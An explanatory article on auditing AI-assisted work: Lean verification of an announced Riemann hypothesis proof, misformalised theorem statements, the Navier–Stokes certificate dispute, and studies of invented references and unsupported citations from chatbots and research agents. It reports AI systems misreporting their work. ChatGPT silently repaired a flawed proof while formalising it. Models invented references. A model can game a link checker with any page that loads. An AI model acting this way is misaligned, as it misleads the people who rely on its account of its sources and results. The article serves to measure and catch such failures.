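Alpöge doesn't claim to understand the whole proof, but he can describe its central idea. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and that some of his descriptions may need correction. The argument descends from a proof Stepanov found decades ago for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Alpöge guided the search toward a promising setting, and Claude then proposed a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of this in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million.

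Some benefits of a proof require only that it be correct. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, and these theorems no longer need the assumption where it matches what Alpöge proved. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics.

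Explanations began to appear within a day. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, writing as nasqret (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the Lean code. The last stages put an upper bound on a certain sum over the primes throughout intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above that bound, so no such zero exists. Zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the bound rules out. All zeros in these pairs must therefore have real part 1/2.

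Rubinstein has written a draft guide to the proof for the zeta function, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The upper bound is the hard part to prove, and the guide reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, but still has to rely on Lean for the bound itself. The guide's text also needs an audit, because Lean checked only the code.

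The original code was a poor starting point for readers. Only one of its files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. A volunteer project found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the library, while the rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. When the volunteers tried deleting code that the final theorems don't use, they removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

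Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead. They expanded its definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it ignoring the old file boundaries, and then restructured it. Some parts needed new arguments. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. It compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. A second edition of about 300,000 lines adds documentation and a reader's guide.

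The rewrite takes much less work to recheck, and mathematicians could conceivably read it. But Claude wrote all of its code and documentation, and the team says that no mathematician has read it through and that no paper accompanies it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not consider an award before late 2028. The listing therefore does not mean that the institute has judged the proof.

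### Has anyone audited it?

The Association for Human Mathematics argues in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. It objects that AI companies put technical validity ahead of accountability, clarity and understanding, and that their way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility. It also says that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct.

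Xataka takes the opposite view and compares Lean's kernel to a financial auditor, who doesn't need to know a company's business to tell whether its accounts balance. It cites the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, as a case in which people understood a proof but could not certify it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organized a computer-checked version, which took from 2003 to 2014.

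Xataka has the better case on whether the steps support the conclusion, because several programs have checked every step. The association's remark about full certainty is true of every proof, and the Kepler referees were much less certain than Sutherland is. About three hours after the association published its statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in their own names, so some people have now taken responsibility for its correctness.

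The association has a stronger case about understanding. Alpöge expects his method to extend to a still broader version of the hypothesis. The kernel's check of the existing proof doesn't show whether he is right. To judge that, someone has to know why the argument works and which parts of it would still hold for the broader version.

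## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not say what the written theorem says, so a correct Lean proof of it proves the wrong theorem. Here are two short examples:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The first line is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the statement doesn't exclude it. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, the statement is false, and an AI system could disprove it in one line without disproving Fermat's theorem.

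The second line is the statement that some real number has a reciprocal of 0. No number does, but Lean gives every division a value, and by convention anything divided by zero is zero. Lean therefore accepts a proof that uses x = 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 avoids the problem, but people rarely write it down because the fraction already implies it.

A definition can also introduce a default value unnoticed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and accepts a theorem about 1/(n + 1), even though that number is undefined in the text.

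### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

Specialists make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of seven, including Kevin Buzzard, wrote Lean statements by hand over ten months for the main results of 50 papers in the Annals, a top mathematics journal. They left the proofs for others to supply.

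The team first rated all 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026 by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 had the easiest rating, meaning Mathlib already contained every definition needed. None had either of the two hardest ratings.

After writing each statement, the team reviewed it for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. When they were unsure what a paper meant, they asked its authors. After this review, they ran the AI audits with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again.

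The model was given the paper and the Lean file and asked to find subtle errors in the theorem or in any definition the theorem relied on. The prompt suggested testing special cases. The model was told not to attempt the paper's own proof, but was invited to look for a much simpler proof or a disproof, since either would suggest a misformalisation. It was to save its proposed corrections on a separate branch of the project without asking questions, and people reviewed them afterwards.

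| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant issue | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper, making its theorem false as written | 7 |
| Mistake in the team's formalisation | 11 |

So 22% of the statements still contained a mistake after experts had written and reviewed them. The true share could be higher, because the audits may have missed some mistakes. It would probably be higher for harder statements, which need new definitions. Browning and colleagues do not describe the eleven mistakes individually, so it is unclear how many would have made a theorem trivial or false. They also do not count the AI suggestions that people rejected, so the audit's false-alarm rate is unknown.

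They list the slips in the published papers and call essentially all of them trivial. In one theorem, the upper bound on a probability is a constant times another quantity times log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. If ℓ is 1, log ℓ is 0, so the bound is 0. But the probability is always greater than 0, so the theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2. An expert would supply this condition without thinking, but a literal Lean translation of the theorem would be false.

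Human reviewers caught two of the ten listed slips. In one of these, a paper defined a constant as the least real number with a certain property instead of the greatest. No least such number exists. Lean's function for the greatest lower bound of a set returns 0 when the set has no lower bound, so a literal translation could have set the constant to 0 without warning.

Six of the ten slips involve an extreme case, such as an empty set, a polynomial of degree 2 or a parameter equal to 1. Others come from a field's unstated conventions. For example, analysts often don't say that a set is measurable, or which meaning of "solution" they intend for a differential equation.

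Before releasing the statements in August, the team fixed every problem they had identified, and by early October nobody had found another misformalisation. By then other groups, mostly using AI, had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true. A statement could still be weaker than the published theorem, although people working closely with the statement would have had a good chance of noticing.

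### The 511 fixes in FormalConjectures

FormalConjectures is a much larger public collection of Lean statements, mainly of open problems. Browning and colleagues report that it held 3,604 statements on October 2, 2026, and that its maintainers had by then merged 511 fixes for misformalisations.

The 511 fixes equal 14% of the 3,604 statements, but the share of current statements that are wrong could be well above or below that. One fix may correct several statements, and one statement may need several fixes. The fixes also accumulate over the life of the project, while 3,604 is the number of statements on a single day. Most importantly, the fixes include only errors that somebody noticed, and the corrected statements are no longer wrong.

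The Annals figure of 11 in 50 is easier to interpret because it counts statements, all of which went through the same audit. But it applies to the statements before they were corrected.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes certificate

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements about them. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* writes all four in Lean. Statement A says that smooth solutions always exist in unbounded space, and B says the same for flows that repeat in every direction. C and D say that solutions can break down in those two settings, and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

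OpenAI released a proof of C and D in September 2026, as a paper and as Lean code. The company made three claims that an auditor should distinguish.

| | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theorem | For every viscosity, there are a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A similar theorem covers the repeating case. | Lean's kernel, once someone has checked the statement |
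| Published theorem | For every viscosity, there is a solution that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, with bounded energy. | The argument in the paper |
| Advertised achievement | The result resolves the Millennium Prize Problem. | A comparison with Clay's wording |

The formal claim follows the description in OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The published claim is from the abstract of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and the advertised claim is from OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

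The first two claims differ slightly. The published theorem describes how the breakdown happens, while the formal theorem states only that no smooth solution lasts. One solution that blows up doesn't rule out another that stays smooth under the same conditions, so the paper also needs a lemma showing that two such solutions must coincide.

The advertised claim fits Clay's wording, since a proof of C is enough, and the announcement mentions the force. But many people take "the equations can blow up" to describe a fluid with no external force, and Liu stresses that the September result does not cover that case. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part had not been released.

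Liu gives another example of how a famous conjecture can differ from the question experts want answered. In July, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, in every dimension above two. Most experts care about dimension two, which the counterexample doesn't settle.

### What the critics questioned

Liu describes the Navier–Stokes dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The critics, Bastounis and colleagues, make a narrower objection. They argue that two intermediate results in the paper differ from the closest results in the Lean code, and that the code therefore doesn't verify the paper's argument. They accept the final formal theorem and agree that the code shows it to be correct.

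The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma solves an equation on a two-dimensional torus and bounds the solution's derivatives in terms of those of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it requires one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of making an infinite sum converge. The paper breaks F into waves with frequencies k, where k is a pair of whole numbers:

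- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4).
- Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by up to about |k|.
- The product is |k|^−3. In two dimensions, a sum of such terms converges whenever the power is below −2.

Using m + 5 derivatives gives |k|^−4, which also converges but is more than the argument needs. The paper's stronger estimate therefore looks sound despite the mismatch. The final theorem doesn't need the stronger estimate, since Lean accepted a proof that uses the weaker one.

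The second mismatch is larger. It concerns equation 10.19, a bound on a pressure term in the lemma showing that two solutions coincide. The Lean version has a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the difference between the two velocities varies from place to place. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, but the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, so Lean has not checked whether the paper applies the theorem correctly.

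Bastounis and colleagues show with a simple example how an AI translator can hide a mistake. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof, even though the argument it was given was wrong.

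OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. It describes the code in its repository as formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which partly answers the critics because it doesn't imply that every lemma matches. The critics are right that the written argument still needs ordinary refereeing, but their examples give no reason to doubt the theorem. The mismatch matters most to someone who wants to reuse a lemma. A mathematician who needs the version with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's proof, because the Lean certificate doesn't cover that version.

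Whether the Lean code matches the written proof also matters to people who want to learn from the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page paper was not written for humans. If readers can't follow a step in the paper, the Lean code may not help, because it may prove something else at that point.

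### Ways to protect the statement

Settling the formal statement before anyone proves it stops a prover from adjusting the wording to suit the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify partly because it was already stated in Mathlib. For other large AI projects, *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggests a template much like the Riemann challenge file, containing only the main theorem and the definitions it depends on. People inspect the template before software compares it with the finished project.

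Rute (2025) also warns that the fixed target can itself be a misformalisation. If so, the comparison software will still confirm that the project proved the target as written, even though it is the wrong theorem.

If two teams formalise a theorem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent, they will probably find a careless mistake made by only one team. They can still miss a mistake that both copied from the source. For example, an erratum to Clay's official Navier–Stokes problem requires the pressure, as well as the velocity, to be periodic in the periodic case. Google DeepMind included this correction, but two teams working from the uncorrected text could both have left it out.

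A proof that two formal versions of a theorem are equivalent must avoid using the theorem itself. Any two proved statements imply each other, so once Fermat's Last Theorem has a Lean proof, anyone can show that it is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. It is therefore best to compare versions while the theorem is still open, or to compare their definitions one by one.

Rute recommends testing each definition by proving small theorems about it, much as programmers write tests for their code. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* includes such theorems, along with proofs that show what was wrong with rejected wordings. A good test for the Navier–Stokes statement would be to drop one condition at a time. In Google DeepMind's version, a velocity field counts as incompressible at any point where it isn't differentiable, because Lean gives its divergence the default value 0 there. This doesn't undermine the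 statement, which separately requires the velocity to be smooth.

Tests find only the kinds of error that someone thinks to look for. But many of the Annals slips involved extreme cases, so trying zero, one and the empty set would be an easy way to start.

An auditor can ask a model to translate the Lean statement back into English, then compare the result with the original wording. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone then has to check the second translation, and that this is as hard as checking the first. The objection is strong for a whole proof, but a specialist can check both versions of a single statement, and the English may reveal a condition that was easy to miss in the code. The model should not see the paper first, because it may then describe the paper's theorem instead of what the code states.

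An AI audit does not replace human review of the formal statement. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error. This is a good reason for people to read the twelve formal statements behind OpenAI's August results, which the company described in its repository only as "agent-reviewed".

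The AI audit worked much better on the Annals statements, where experts had written the code and judged each proposed correction. Models can also help after an expert has chosen what to compare. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe the mismatch when Bastounis and colleagues pointed it to each of the two disputed Navier–Stokes passages. They had told the model they suspected a mistranslation. Such a prompt may also produce false alarms, so they checked the paper and the code by hand.

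## Invented references in the scientific literature

Even checking that a cited source exists, the easiest check on a citation, can go wrong. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference. The journal's editor still queried one, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added. Topaz told this story to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* and said it prompted a study of how many invented references are published.

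### An audit of 97 million references

For their audit, published in The Lancet in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Those papers contain about 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number the PubMed index assigns to each paper, and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

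CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure, which had three stages:

1. **Looking up the identifier.** Software fetched the record for each identifier from PubMed and Crossref, a registry of publications. It then scored how closely the record's text matched the details in the reference.
2. **Filtering the mismatches.** A series of filters removed harmless differences. The team used AI here to tell inventions from untidy formatting, such as informally shortened titles.
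3. **Searching for the paper.** The team looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of the four listed the paper, the reference counted as fabricated. If the paper existed under a different identifier, it counted as a reference error.

The team validated the system on 500 records with independent human reviewers and found that 91% of its flags were right. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. They are hard to limit because invented references are rare. The audit flagged 4,046 references, about one in 24,000, whereas a checker that wrongly flagged one sound reference in every 1,000 would have raised about 97,000 false alarms. At 91% precision, about 360 of the audit's flags were wrong, or roughly one for every 270,000 references checked.

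| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of chatbots from late 2022, allowing for the months it takes to write and publish a paper. But the audit could not establish the cause, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed. In the worst case the team describes, 18 of the 30 references checked in a urology paper were invented. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

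Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The missing detail matters because an AI system made many of the distinctions the count depends on.

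### Why the count is probably too low

Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that Topaz calls the figures "conservative underestimates". The audit covered only open-access papers, and its validation did not measure what share of invented references it caught, so nobody knows how many it missed.

The audit's biggest gap is probably the references it excluded. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference carried an identifier that belonged to another paper or to no paper. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that the most blatant inventions are therefore likely to be among the excluded 23%. They also suspect that publishers' matching software, not the authors, attached many of the wrong identifiers. The reader found a materials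 science paper with at least nine apparently invented references by searching for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

The Columbia team has since checked 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, using a different identifier, the DOI. The share of affected papers rose there too, from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

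*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) also estimates the total, but without judging any single reference. It measures the share of cited titles that match nothing in the databases and subtracts the share from before language models were common. If 3% of titles went unmatched then and 3.4% do now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%. This method doesn't need identifiers, but it assumes that nothing else has changed in what people cite or what the databases cover. An auditor also can't use it to identify which references are fake.

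### Few corrections

When the team finished its audit, publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 (1.6%) of the 2,810 affected papers. Rock-Torcivia reports that none of those corrections or retractions was about the invented references.

Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on one, and would correct the rest. Topaz's policy seems more proportionate, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. An auditor should still treat a single invented reference as a warning, because it shows that the authors left at least one source unchecked.

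### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Research agents mostly cite web pages, which have no single index. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 23,269 web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two were research agents, and eight were models with web search.

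A program requested each page. If the request failed for any reason other than the site refusing access, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was no archived copy, the team counted the address as invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
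|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were dead with no archived copy. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent addresses more often than models with search (10.7% versus 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The result therefore reflects one product more than research agents in general.

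The team calls its rates of invention lower bounds, partly because it left out pages that blocked the program. But the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as invented. All ten systems are now old. In a larger test of three models, two of them somewhat newer, 8.2% of 168,021 addresses were dead.

### Letting models correct their own links

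Rao and colleagues turned the check into a small program, urlhealth, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The models could test each address and replace those that failed. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final figures leave out addresses that the tool could not classify, which made up 10% to 20% of the addresses the models proposed. When the team opened 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified addresses is dead here, they would add one or two percentage points of dead links, more than the tool confirmed. The improvement would still be large for GPT-5.1 but more modest for Claude.

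The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were not live. Even a capable model can pass the test by replacing a dead address with that of any page that loads, even an irrelevant one.

### References with real parts

Invented references are hardest to spot when their parts are real. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper citing a nonexistent Nature article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Looking up the author and the journal separately would not expose the invention, because both are real. A checker has to find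 a single record that contains all the details.

A real identifier attached to the wrong title is also deceptive, because the link works. Rao and colleagues' tool would label the address live, although they say that checking addresses would catch this kind of fake. To catch it, a checker must compare the title on the page with the title in the reference, as the Lancet audit did.

Authors can introduce false references themselves when they use AI to format citations. Two researchers gave Microsoft Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources and asked it to write out the references, which an ordinary database lookup would have supplied without inventing any. Most of the resulting references matched nothing in public databases, and PNAS retracted their commentary in July 2026, according to ifeng.com's *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026).

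Of the 600 unclassified addresses, 57% led to working sites that showed a paywall or otherwise blocked access. An auditor can use an index entry to confirm that a paywalled article exists, but still can't read the article.

Other pages change after someone cites them. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found that more than 70% of web addresses in the Harvard Law Review, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the material originally cited. A link checker will pass an address that now shows different content. The auditor needs an archived copy from around the date of the citation, and a research agent could make this easier by saving each page it reads.

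### Checking one reference

Here is a careless citation of the Lancet audit, made up for this example:

> Topaz M, Gupta P. Fabricated references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. Lancet 2026; 407: 1779–81.

Code can split a reference into author, title, journal, year, volume and pages. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a tool that checks a paper's references offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools and found that errors in extracting references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases limited the tools' performance.

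An exact search for the careless title finds nothing, because the real title is "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers". The next step is to look for similar titles. One similarity score divides the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across them. Here the titles share 5 of 11 distinct words, which gives 0.45.

Suppose a chatbot invents a paper called "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million veterinary papers". This title shares 8 of 10 words with the real one, so it scores 0.8. That is higher than the careless title's score, so any cutoff that accepts the careless title will also accept the invented one.

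In the first case, the other details identify the source. Code can look up page 1779 of volume 407 of The Lancet, find the real letter and confirm that Topaz and Gupta are among its authors. When the details are missing or conflict, a person has to check. Topaz and Gupta also wrote the 2026 audit of science and engineering papers. If the citation had given only their names, the year and the title "Fabricated references in scientific papers", it could have referred to either study, and someone would have had to read the citing sentence to decide which.

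Judgment is also necessary when a search finds nothing. An article missing from every index is almost certainly fake if the reference places it in Nature, but a local report or an old conference paper may be unindexed. For this reason, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and the reference contained details the reviewers could show to be false. They did not count incomplete references to identifiable works.

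A reference may pass all these checks and still not support the claim it is cited for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a retracted study of China's space industry whose references included a Chinese government policy document on eye health.

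## Research agents whose sources do not support their claims

A research agent can cite a real, relevant page for something the page does not contain, because it usually writes its report from its own notes instead of from the sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable? (2026)* describes a loop in which the agent plans, searches, reads, analyses or synthesises at each step, then adds the result to its working material. When the loop ends, the agent writes the report from that material. In larger systems, an orchestrator assigns tasks to several agents and assembles the report.

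A research agent's claims can lose their support at any stage of its work. If the agent plans only to check whether a treatment works, it may never find the trials in which the treatment failed. Its search may return pages that are on the right topic but report something other than what it claims. Rasheed and colleagues describe a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The agent can also leave out a sentence needed to understand an excerpt, or drop a condition when it summarizes a source.

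The table follows a made-up claim about a drug through these stages.

| Stage | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1, a trial report | Among adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 20% in the first three months. After a year there was no difference. | |
| Search excerpt | The drug reduced falls by 20% in the first three months. | Drops the age group and the later result |
| Note on three sources | The drug reduces falls by 20% [1, 2, 3]. | Drops the time limit and blurs which source gave the figure |
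| Draft report | The drug reduces falls by 20%. | Drops the citations |
| Final report | The drug reduces falls by 20% [2]. | Adds a citation to source 2, a review of drugs and falls that does not give the figure |

Replacing the citation with source 1 would not fully repair the sentence, because it would still lack the age group and the time limit.

### DeepTRACE's two matrices

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited finished answers from nine public products (four AI search engines and five research agents). Of its 303 questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

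Software split each answer into statements and fetched the listed sources. An AI judge then decided, for each pair of a statement and a source, whether the source supported the statement. This took about 80,000 judgments. The audit has eight measures:

- One-sided answers give only one side of a debate question.
- Overconfident answers are one-sided and also use the most confident language.
- Relevant statements help to answer the question, unlike greetings and filler.
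- Uncited sources appear in the source list but not in the text.
- Unsupported statements are relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- Source necessity is the share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements.
- Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting pairs that the answer cites.

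The last two come from a pair of matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix C has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The support matrix F has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement. This made-up example shows both at once:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Cited, supports | Supports | |
| Statement 2 | | Cited | Supports |
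| Statement 3 | Cited | | |
| Statement 4 | | Cited, supports | Supports |

There are four citations, and two of them point to a source that supports the statement. There are five supporting pairs, of which the answer cites two. So:

citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ = 2/4 = 50%

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ = 2/5 = 40%

Statements 2 and 3 both have a bad citation, but an auditor should treat them differently. Statement 2 only needs to cite source C instead of source B. None of the sources support Statement 3, so someone has to find new evidence for it or delete it.

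Here are the results for the five research agents in August 2025:

| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

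Listing more sources did not ensure better support. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer, three times as many as GPT-5, but did not cite two-thirds of them.

The exact figures may be unreliable. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the human labels was only 0.62. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text, ten points lower than in its table. Perplexity's row in the table is also hard to interpret. Its average answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. That could happen only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant.

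OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models behind their agents, and the other products have probably changed as well.

### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models as research agents on 130 questions. An ordinary program extracted each citation and the sentences it covered. The team then checked whether the link worked, and an AI judge checked whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts.

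| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The first two scores are high largely because the search tool returns addresses of real pages, chosen by topic. An agent that copies those addresses correctly will do well on both checks. To pass the third, the agent has to report a particular fact from a particular page without changing it. The final citation in the drug example would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

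Newer models were not always better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open models in the test had a more basic problem, as they produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

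That explanation is plausible, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, and an agent limited to two tool calls may have produced very few. For example, 11 supported citations out of 14 would give 78.6%.

Some of the method's rules may also make the fact scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, the judge would have missed any support further down. People reviewed 50 to 100 judgments to calibrate the judge, but the team does not report how often the judge agreed with them.

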